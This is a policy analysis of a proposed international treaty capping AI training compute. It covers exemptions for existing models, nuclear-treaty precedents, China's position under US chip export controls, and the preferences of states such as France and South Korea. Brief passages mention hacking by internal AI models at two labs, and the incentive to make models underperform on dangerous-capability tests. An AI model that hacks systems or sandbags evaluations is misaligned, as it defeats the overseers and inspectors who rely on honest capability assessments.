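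Retirement is hard to verify because weights take up little space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. Running it takes about 1,000 gigabytes of chip memory. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and a cluster that size has 1,280 gigabytes. A state could therefore keep a retired model in secret and run it on a small scale. Serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies to do research, would need data centres that inspectors could watch.

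### The rush before a cut-off date

If a treaty exempts every model trained before it takes effect, developers have a strong reason to train the largest model they can before that date. In ordinary competition, a better model replaces a frontier model within about a year. The draft treaty might last for decades, and the last model trained before the cut-off could remain the best for that whole period, so its owner could justify spending far more on it.

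Suppose a leader trains its 3 × 10^26 FLOP models on 100,000 H100s in 90 days. If governments announce a ban that starts in a year, the leader can run the same chips for the whole year and reach about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. If it also uses 200,000 chips that were serving customers, it can reach nearly 3.7 × 10^27, about twelve times its usual run. A follower with a tenth of the chips could do the same at a tenth of the scale. The ratio of their training compute would not change, but both would enter the treaty with much more powerful models, trained in a hurry.

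The drafters expect governments to share information first, then give notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. This may be the only politically realistic path, but it would give developers years of warning.

Governments could remove the reason to rush models through training before the treaty by exempting only those that existed on the day the talks began, but millions of people might be using newer models by the time the treaty was signed. They could instead freeze large training runs during the talks, but that would require some of the treaty's inspections to start before it was signed.

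Inspectors would also need to know when a model was trained, because a developer could train one after the cut-off and claim that it was older. Before the cut-off, developers could register a cryptographic hash of each model they wanted to exempt, and any model without a registered hash would get no exemption. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, but it does not reveal the file's contents. Registration would stop backdating, although it would not show how much compute went into a model.

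### Europe's two-year transition

The EU gives old models extra time to comply instead of a permanent exemption. Under *Article 111* of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), they do not have to retrain an old model or make it unlearn data where that is not feasible, but they must disclose and justify any missing information. A treaty that licensed models after they were trained would probably need a similar concession, since developers may not have kept the records that inspectors would want.

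It was harder to decide how to treat an old model that is later modified. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. An earlier draft of the guidelines applied the same test to the original developer, but the final version does not. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) says there is a good argument that a developer can keep modifying its old model without losing the extra time, unless it carries out another large pre-training run.

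Before the guidelines came out, Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued for extending the transition period to every modified version of an old model. The firm thought that regulating a minor tweak but not the underlying model would be farcical, and that any line between small and large changes would be arbitrary. The extension is reasonable for paperwork that everyone must complete by 2027, but under a treaty ceiling it would let the leading state's old models improve without limit.

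A cap of one third would also favour the leader, whereas a fixed cap would allow every owner the same amount of further training. The one-third cap would allow 10^26 FLOP of further training on the leader's old model, a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft, but only 10^24 FLOP on the smaller builder's.

The Act gives extra time only to models that were on the market by August 2025, so a model that had been trained but not released by then does not qualify. In a treaty, the same test would deny the leader an exemption for its hidden models, but it would also encourage developers to release models before testing them properly.

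### The 1967 cut-off and India's objection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covered the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other states could join only if they gave up nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so no state could qualify by rushing to test.

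The date was India's main complaint, according to Raina (2022). India had not tested a device by then. Its government called the treaty discriminatory because it placed unequal obligations on the two classes of state. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* points out that the five nuclear-weapon states could go on adding to their arsenals without breaking the treaty. China's 1964 test had put it among the five, but it also called the treaty discriminatory and did not join until 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

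India had mixed motives for criticising the NPT. *NPT@50*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, uses archival documents to argue that India's idealism about disarmament hid a pursuit of national interest. Weiss (2009), in *India and the NPT*, describes India criticising the rules as discriminatory while building its own weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its interest in the bomb gave it a reason to complain, but the treaty did treat nuclear and non-nuclear states differently.

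The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted 191 parties even though it exempted states that already had nuclear weapons. In the mid-1960s American intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to acquire them, but only five more did so after the treaty, and one of those, South Africa, later gave its weapons up. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) acknowledges that it is debatable how much of this was due to the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew. An AI treaty with a similar exemption might also attract most countries but fail to attract or keep the few that were close to building large models themselves.

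The MIRI draft exempts existing models but bans larger new ones for everyone. In that respect its exemption is narrower than the one in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the five recognised nuclear powers keep producing weapons.

### Pakistan and existing stocks

A proposed treaty on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs, is closer to a training ceiling because it would stop production for everyone. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to negotiate a ban on producing this material for weapons, but left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks. The conference works by consensus, which has let Pakistan block the negotiations since 2009.

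Pakistan argues that India has more fissile material, so a ban on production that left existing stocks untouched would make Pakistan's disadvantage permanent. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had already announced that they had stopped production for weapons, so such a ban would change little for them. Critics reply that the delay has let Pakistan keep producing material. Like India's complaint, Pakistan's objection is self-serving but describes the proposal accurately.

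A lagging AI state could object on the same grounds, and more strongly, to a ceiling that exempts old models. A stock of fissile material limits how many bombs a state can build because each bomb uses some of it up, but running a model does not use up its weights. The lagging state could also block any treaty that needed its signature.

### Is an exemption worth its price?

There are two practical reasons to exempt models trained before the treaty. Nobody can recall weights that others have copied, and the states with the best models might refuse to sign without an exemption. The points scale from the earlier example gives a rough test of the second argument. Suppose the treaty sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and that without the treaty the leader, follower and smaller builder would each train a model 2.5 times larger next year. With an exemption, each loses only that growth, and the ratio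 between leader and follower stays at 10 to 1.

| Old models | Leader, little worry | Follower, little worry | Leader, much worry | Follower, much worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Retired | −2.75 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 6.4 |

A leader that worries little about other states' models would refuse both treaties, although a small concession elsewhere could persuade it to sign the one that exempts existing models. A very worried leader would sign either but slightly prefers retirement, because its rivals would have to retire their models too. A leader in between would sign only the treaty with the exemption. With these invented weights, the leader accepts an exemption once it values a tenfold cut in another state's model at about 0.8 points, but accepts retirement only once that value reaches 1.5. An exemption also gives the leader and the follower equal gains, which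 answers Grieco's concern about partners that gain more. The follower, however, prefers retirement at both levels of worry.

The argument about copies applies only to models whose weights are public or stolen. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off, and inspectors can check that the model is no longer running on a large scale.

A more serious objection is that an exemption protects the most capable existing models, which may be the most dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control the use of a model, as well as new training, if it could cause a catastrophe simply by running or could automate much of AI research. They thought the models of August 2025 were below that level. A treaty signed now could not safely rely on that judgement, after the hacking by internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

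Governments could exempt only those models that tests show lack dangerous capabilities in hacking, weapons development and AI research, and require owners to keep the others switched off. The leading state would bear most of the burden, because its models are the most likely to fail, so it would have a strong reason to make them underperform on the tests.

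## What would China gain or lose from a threshold while chip controls last?

A treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without China. China would have to judge any proposed threshold while US export controls limit its supply of AI chips. Those controls can already slow Chinese training runs, so China would have to consider what further restrictions a treaty would add and whether it would lift any existing ones.

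### What Chinese companies can get

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. Sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications one by one, on condition that the chips pass through the United States, where they are tested and incur a 25% tariff. It approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), each can buy up to 75,000 chips.

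Few H200s reached the mainland. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* says that none had reportedly shipped by the May summit because Beijing restricted purchases. In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. James (2026) explains in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

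Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, and at that price $2.4 billion buys fewer than 80,000 chips. Nvidia must therefore have sold most of the 600,000 at other times or not at all, unless that figure is too high.

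Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad until 19 November, when a new American rule restricted this. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

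The rule contains a compute threshold of its own. It defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s or H200s. With the assumptions used for earlier clusters, they could perform:

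750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days

That is a little over half of what DeepSeek used to train R1. In a full year the same chips would deliver just under 10^25 FLOP. Chinese developers could rent more chips by using several unlinked data centres, since the rule adds chips together only within one site or across linked sites, but unlinked sites are much less useful for a single large training run.

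Congress may tighten the controls further. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Another proposal, the MATCH Act, would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. In July, when lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

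### How far apart are the two countries in compute?

Parrack put American AI compute at about nine times China's. In December the research firm Rhodium Group projected how that gap would change under two American policies. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the looser policy lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, and the gap peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027. The stricter policy enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the 2027 gap from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. By 2030 much also depends on how many chips China can make itself:

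| American policy | China's chip production | US to China compute, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | Grows slowly | 5 to 1 |
| Looser | Grows quickly | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter | Grows slowly | 17 to 1 |
| Stricter | Grows quickly | 5 to 1 |

Estimates for individual Chinese models are much scarcer. R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, dates from early 2025, and there is no comparable public figure for the strongest Chinese models of late 2026. Chip deliveries give a rough idea of what their developers could train. A company that put 10,000 H200s into one cluster for 90 days could train a model with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the follower plans to use in the worked example. Domestic chips, older Nvidia stock and rented data centres would add to that.

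China trails the United States by less in capability than in compute. After Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. In December, Raschka had estimated a gap of about three months for open models. Chinese developers may be using more efficient methods or distilling American models, and American companies may be using most of their extra compute to serve customers and run experiments. These explanations have different consequences for a ceiling, because a ceiling limits only the size of training runs.

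### Three reasons to want a low ceiling

A low ceiling would constrain the country with more compute more. If each country's largest runs were proportional to its total compute, a ceiling low enough to bind both would erase an American advantage of 12 to 1 in 2027. China would gain about 1.1 points on the scale used earlier, where a tenfold change in the ratio counts as one point. By 2030 the gain would be 1.2 points if the gap reached 17 to 1, but only 0.5 points if it were 3 to 1. Tighter chip controls therefore make a low ceiling more attractive to China.

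This probably overstates the gain, because a country's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, so a ceiling at that level might not constrain American companies much. China would have to push for 10^25 FLOP or lower to be fairly sure of constraining them, and it would then have to give up large runs of its own.

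A ceiling would also make hoarding chips less useful. With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 H200s reaches the limit in 29 days, and a company with a million chips could not train a bigger model. China could worry less about matching American purchases. But spare chips would still help with serving customers and running experiments. They would also help if the treaty broke down, because a country with 12 times as many chips could finish a forbidden run in a twelfth of the time. To make hoarding pointless, a treaty would have to limit chip stocks or large clusters as well as training runs.

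The third argument is that a ceiling rewards efficiency, which Chinese developers have had to learn. If every training run is the same size, the country with better training methods builds the better model. Fudan University's analysis cites Stanford's AI Index, which finds China ahead in publications, patents and talent development. However, finding better methods also takes compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a country with 12 times as much compute would do research about three and a half times as fast. China could easily fall behind on methods unless it kept learning from American ones.

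### Three reasons to refuse

Depending on its terms, a treaty might make China's temporary chip shortage permanent. China has some reason to expect the shortage to ease, since Chinese designs made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in its home market in 2025. A uniform ceiling on training runs would give both countries the same limit, so China would lose only the chance to pull ahead later. Compute budgets based on present stocks would be much worse for China. Suppose a treaty fixed national budgets at Rhodium's 12 to 1 ratio in 2027, and China could otherwise have narrowed the gap to 5 to 1 by 2030. China would then have less than half the compute, relative to the United States, that it could have had without the treaty.

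Inspections could expose China's domestic chipmaking, which Washington is trying to hold back. To check a declared FLOP total, inspectors would want to know how many chips a data centre has, how fast they are and how often they fail. With data from several sites, they could estimate how many working chips Chinese factories produce, and perhaps which imported machines those factories depend on. American officials could use the same information to write the next round of export controls, and they would also learn about any smuggled Nvidia chips. Iraq obstructed inspectors for a similar reason in a case Coe and Vaynman studied.

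A tamper-proof meter that reported only the FLOP total would reveal less, but China would immediately distrust an American one. The rule that H200s pass through the United States for testing has already raised Chinese concerns about tampering and backdoors. Engineers from both countries would probably have to design the meter together, and China would also need to fit it to its own chips.

The last objection is that a treaty limiting only training runs would leave the United States able to restrict China's chip supply after China signs. It could accept a ceiling in the spring and tighten chip rules in the autumn, leaving China with fewer chips for hospitals and factories as well as smaller training runs. China would therefore want some promise about supply before accepting a limit. But chip controls also reduce what the United States needs to offer, since they can slow China to some degree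 without its consent.

### What officials and scholars in China have said

Chinese officials have spoken about AI safety mostly in general terms. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. The foreign ministry said in May that China and the United States should work together on both developing and governing AI. Before that month's summit, Ambassador Xie proposed to "check brakes before setting off". None of these statements includes a compute figure. In early September, Xiao (2026) observed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks.

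The most specific conditions came from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. On 30 August it said that the United States must prove its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before "substantive" talks could begin. It also demanded that all participants jointly draw a clear distinction "between genuine security threats and mere technological competition". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account often signals official thinking, which makes the post stronger evidence of the government's position than an academic's essay but weaker than a ministry statement.

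Chinese officials met Bessent in Manhattan three weeks later, so Beijing did not treat these conditions as absolute. The White House accord that followed is voluntary, so it may not meet the demand for equal rules either. The post may have been an opening position or an attempt to influence the agenda.

A compute threshold could meet part of what the post asked for. It would apply equally to companies in both countries, and the two governments could choose the number together instead of adopting 10^26 from American law. But the post also rejected American "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order that American companies had partly defined. Beijing would probably see chip restrictions as technological competition presented as security, so it has a motive to raise them in any talks about a threshold.

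Scholars have given more detail, though they do not speak for the government. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina, quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who said China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She favoured exchanging information on evaluations and incidents, within a limited set of high-risk issues. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, and suggested that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

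The Fudan analysis, which deals most directly with chips, calls them the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. It says China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of purchases instead of fair market access. None of these scholars proposes a ceiling on training. On the American side, Bessent has described the aim of the talks as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which would not require either country to train less.

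### Would pressure produce a deal?

In October two American academics, Goldstein and Salib (2026), proposed using chip controls to obtain a treaty. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling China to encourage a mutual deal. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls want them for a different purpose. As Rhodium Group summarizes their case, the United States can risk slowing down only if controls hold China back at the same time, which does not require China to sign a treaty.

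Goldstein and Salib's threat would work by changing what each side gets if talks fail. In Rhodium's projection for 2027, strict enforcement halves the compute available to China relative to the United States. On the points scale, halving the follower's largest run lowers its score by 0.3 for capability and 0.3 for position, and raises the leader's by 0.3 for position. A leader very worried about catastrophe gains another 0.6 because its rival trains smaller models. With no treaty, restricted chip supplies therefore move the follower from zero to −0.6 and a very worried leader from zero to 0.9.

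The table compares these outcomes with those of two treaties from the earlier examples, assuming the leader lifts its chip controls once both countries sign. The first treaty sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but exempts existing models, so the leader stays ahead. The second sets the same limit on planned runs, which brings both countries to the same level.

| Treaty and state | Score with treaty | Score if talks fail and the leader throttles |
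|---|---|---|
| Leader stays ahead: very worried leader | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Leader stays ahead: follower with little worry | −0.25 | −0.6 |
| Equal runs: very worried leader | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Equal runs: very worried follower | 5.25 | −0.6 |

Without a threat, the follower would refuse the treaty that keeps the leader ahead, because the treaty scores below zero for the follower. The threat makes refusing worse than signing. The leader still slightly prefers the treaty, so the two sides can now agree.

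Pressure has the opposite effect on the treaty that equalises runs. Without a threat, both countries would have signed it, since both scored above zero. But a leader that can get 0.9 by throttling has no reason to accept 0.25, so the bargaining zone closes.

These results are awkward for Goldstein and Salib's proposal. In the example, the threat helps to obtain a treaty that keeps China behind, which they expect China to reject, and is least helpful for an equal treaty, which China would be most likely to accept. Their case is stronger if China expects to overtake the United States without a treaty. China would then refuse even an equal treaty, and a threat to restrict chips would lower its expectations. Their case is also stronger if throttling harms the United States. Lost chip sales or Chinese retaliation would lower the leader's 0.9 and make a treaty more attractive, although China might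 then doubt that the United States would carry out the threat.

The United States has already carried out much of this threat. The remote-access rule is in force and Nvidia is no longer shipping H200s. Beijing has also been turning H200s away, so threatening to withhold them would have limited effect. The United States could still enforce the existing rules more strictly or restrict chipmaking equipment.

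A threat also works only if the other side believes it will be lifted in return for a concession. The Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS 2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks, so he could offer to ease the rule in return for a ceiling. A ban passed by Congress is much harder to trade. If the AI Overwatch Act became law this month, negotiators could not offer Blackwell chips until about June 2028, unless Congress allowed exceptions.

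Pressure could also make a later treaty harder to verify. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips. If he was right, more Chinese compute would come from factories whose output foreign governments cannot easily count. In Rhodium's strict scenario, the gap in 2030 is 17 to 1 or 5 to 1, depending on how quickly those factories expand. The threat would weaken as they expanded, so Washington would have more leverage in the next year or two than by the end of the decade.

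The November rule was a small test of how Beijing reacts to new restrictions. The Commerce Department released it four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes warm exchanges between the leaders while their dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. New restrictions evidently don't have to end the dialogue. But the AI points the leaders agreed on did not require China to train smaller models.

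### Chips in exchange for a ceiling

The United States could instead offer to sell China chips if it accepted a ceiling. The ceiling would make these sales less risky, because Chinese developers could not use the extra chips to train larger models. They could still use the chips to serve customers, which is what many Chinese companies need. American suppliers would also know how many chips they had delivered and where, which would give inspectors a better starting count of China's chips.

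Selling China chips in exchange for its agreement to a ceiling would make the ceiling less valuable to China, because the chips would reduce the American advantage that the ceiling would cancel. China would still gain from having both, but it would have less reason to accept a very low ceiling once the chips had arrived.

China could also use delivered chips to break out of the agreement. If the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong ran as one cluster at the usual 40% of their peak, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than an hour and 10^26 in about five days. Clusters of that size take a long time to build, and inspectors could watch for one. The United States could also send the chips in stages and stop if China broke the agreement. A batch of 50,000 would need about two months to reach 10^26, which leaves more time to respond.

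Rented computing is easier to take back. The United States could allow Chinese companies to use American cloud providers, as in Rhodium's looser scenario, and cut off access after a breach. The provider could also measure how much compute each customer used. These features are drawbacks for China, because its companies would have to run valuable models on a rival's machines and the United States could withdraw the service for reasons unrelated to the treaty. According to the Fudan analysis, China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unstable or insecure.

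Beijing has refused to import most of the H200s available to it, which suggests that it would not give up much for them. It might give up more for an end to restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which would let it produce its own chips. But that concession would be the hardest for Washington to reverse, since China would keep the machines if the treaty failed.

Relief from the remote-access rule may be the easiest offer to test. The Commerce Department is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January and can still change it. From 17 February, data centres without a licence risk further export restrictions if they keep serving large Chinese customers. Negotiators could offer fixed-term licences to Chinese companies that report their large training runs, and ask American companies to report theirs above the same threshold. China's response would show how much it values access to chips, though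 not whether it would accept a ceiling.

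## Which threshold would suit states building their own models?

Several countries besides China are trying to catch up with the United States. Developers in France, South Korea, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates train large models, partly so that their countries can rely less on American and Chinese ones. None of these governments appears to have said publicly what compute threshold it would accept in a treaty, so the preferences described here are inferences, mostly from the size of their models and the chips they have or plan to buy.

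### How large are their training runs?

South Korean developers publish the most detail. In 2025 the government started a competition to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). Three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. SK Telecom planned its first entry around a compute budget of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, using 1,024 H200 chips for 75 days, and its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) lists reducing reliance on foreign models as an aim.

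Its second entry used 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about 70 days. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the usual rule of thumb counts only those. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens of pre-training data:

6 × 33 × 10^9 × 8.2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

In October the government announced a much bigger project. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), mostly in 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, to compete with the leading Chinese open models (Nam, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026)). If each chip did only as much work as SK Telecom got from a B200, the cluster would deliver about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If each ran at 40% of a peak of 4 × 10^15 operations a second, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^26. Work would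 start in March 2027 if the National Assembly passes the budget this month (凤凰网, *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026)).

France depends on a private company, Mistral, which trained its Large 4 model over roughly two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The training run used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips worked at the same rate as SK Telecom's, or 2 × 10^25 if they ran at 40% of their peak. The model covers every official EU language, and Mistral promotes it as a way for customers to run AI on their own machines.

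The other countries are harder to place relative to a threshold. Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained a 172-billion-parameter model on 2.1 trillion tokens in 2024, and a state institute in Abu Dhabi trained the 180-billion-parameter Falcon on 3.5 trillion in 2023. Newer models from the same countries have probably overtaken both. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 chips about as fast as an H100. In November 2025 the United States allowed a Saudi company, Humain, and an Emirati one, G42, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, though both also sell computing to customers. India subsidises chips for many start-ups and researchers, so its national total of chips is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run.

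| Country | Model or hardware | Training compute (FLOP) | Lowest ceiling that would spare it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A.X K2, 2026 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Japan | 172-billion-parameter model, 2024 | 2 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| UAE | Falcon 180B, 2023 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| France | Mistral Large 4, 2026 | 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Britain | Isambard-AI for 90 days | 1.7 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
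| South Korea | Planned frontier cluster for 90 days | 4 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 or 10^27 |
| Saudi Arabia | 35,000 Blackwell chips for 90 days | up to 2.7 × 10^26 | 10^27 |

### What each threshold would do to them

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would force all of these developers to train smaller models than they already have. The MIRI draft would also limit how they build on older models, because it caps further training of models that predate the treaty at 10^23 FLOP. LG AI Research made its latest model, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, by enlarging an older one to more than three times its size and training it further. Under that cap, a Korean developer could not repeat this on a useful scale.

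Under a threshold of 10^25 operations, SK Telecom could train a model six times larger than its current one, while Mistral would have to stay at or slightly below its present size. Mistral is so close to the threshold that whether it had to cut back could depend on how operations are counted. The threshold would probably end South Korea's new project, because the project would not need 10,000 Vera Rubin chips if a quarter of them could finish the largest permitted run in 90 days, even at SK Telecom's rate.

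A ceiling of 10^26 looks best for France. Mistral's training runs could grow at least fivefold, and no American or Chinese developer could train a model above that limit. It would suit South Korea about as well, since its planned cluster would come close to the limit without going far past it. A ceiling of 10^27 would allow every programme in the table, but it would also allow the leader's planned run in the four-state example, so these countries would gain little from it.

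South Korea's interest therefore changed greatly within a few months. In August its largest published runs were around 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a ceiling of 10^25 would not have restricted them. The October plan needs a ceiling four to twelve times higher. The government has not yet bought the chips, so it could still give up the project fairly cheaply, but doing so will be much harder in a year.

A ceiling would also give South Korea a target that moved more slowly. The government has acknowledged that rapid progress abroad put its 95% goal further out of reach. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). If nobody could train above 10^26 FLOP, the frontier would advance only through better methods. SK Telecom has shown that it can find some.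 According to Edaily, its second model trained on fewer tokens than its first but scored 32 percentage points higher on average across a set of benchmarks, although the company had also added much more data for currently popular kinds of task.

How a treaty treats existing models may matter more to South Korea than where it sets the threshold. Officials date their change of plan to April, when Anthropic previewed Mythos, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gives cyber threats as a reason for the new project. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (Park, 2026) reports that fear of losing access to foreign models also sped up the project. If a treaty exempted Mythos but set a ceiling too low to build its equal, South Korea would depend permanently on an American company for the tool it most wants to own. It would presumably reject such a treaty, even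 if it could accept the same ceiling without the exemption.

If the threshold triggers a licence instead of a ban, setting it at 10^26 FLOP would exempt Mistral and perhaps the Korean cluster. It may exempt the leaders too, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less. A threshold of 10^25 would cover the leaders much more reliably, but Mistral and the Korean project would also have to apply for licences. Mistral already faces European duties at that level, so France might not object to the threshold itself. France and South Korea would probably object to a licensing body that the United States and China controlled.

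### Could they reach the frontier together?

In November 2025, 29 researchers and policy experts from Europe, Canada, South Korea, India and elsewhere argued that such states should build frontier models jointly. They call them "bridge powers". Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, start from how far behind each country is alone. They put the United States at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, China at 231,000, and all the G7 countries except the United States at 79,000. They also project what it will cost to stay at the frontier:

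| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading compute cluster | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

South Korea's $3.5 billion would cover the 2027 training run but only a third of the cluster. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so several countries can split the cost. Abecassis and colleagues point to Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 chips, and to five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. They cite the research centre CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

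The hardware figures are plausible. All 79,000 chips running together for 90 days would deliver 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the leader's planned run in the worked example, and one gigafactory could deliver slightly more, even with H100s. But the 79,000 chips are spread across many sites and have other users, and the gigafactories were still only planned. Abecassis and colleagues expect that keeping up would take significantly more investment.

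The paper's figure for talent is weaker. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or now work in a country other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left long ago for well-paid jobs in California, and the paper doesn't estimate how many would return.

A joint project would change which ceiling its members wanted. On its own, France could accept a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP without giving up anything it appears to have planned. If it were a partner in a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the same ceiling would mean cutting that run by two thirds, so France would have a reason to hold out for 10^27. South Korea's preference would shift the same way. A leading state that wanted these countries' support for a 10^26 ceiling would do better to ask before they committed money to a shared cluster.

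A low ceiling would also remove much of the reason for states to pool resources. If chips rent for $4 an hour, Mistral's two months of training cost about $23 million, excluding salaries, experiments and failed runs. Under a ceiling near the size of that run, France could train as large a model as anyone for about a fiftieth of what Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading run to cost in 2026. Neither the ceiling nor a joint data centre would supply the leaders' training methods or the chips they use for research.

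Governments that expect no treaty still have good reason to start pooling resources. If they do, a ceiling of 10^26 would become harder to negotiate, because a third group of states would have a large cluster to protect. Abecassis and colleagues see frontier models as valuable leverage in future negotiations. They may be right, but the states holding those models would want large concessions in return for giving them up.

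### The case for strict limits on the leaders

These states would suffer from an AI disaster that began in an American or Chinese data centre, and they have little say over what happens there. A government that cares mainly about this risk should want a low threshold, even if its own developers have to shrink their plans. On the invented points scale, leaving relative position aside, even a smaller builder that worries little scores higher as the ceiling falls, with 0 at 10^26, 0.75 at 10^25 and 1.25 at 10^24, because its own cut is small compared with the cuts it obtains from others.

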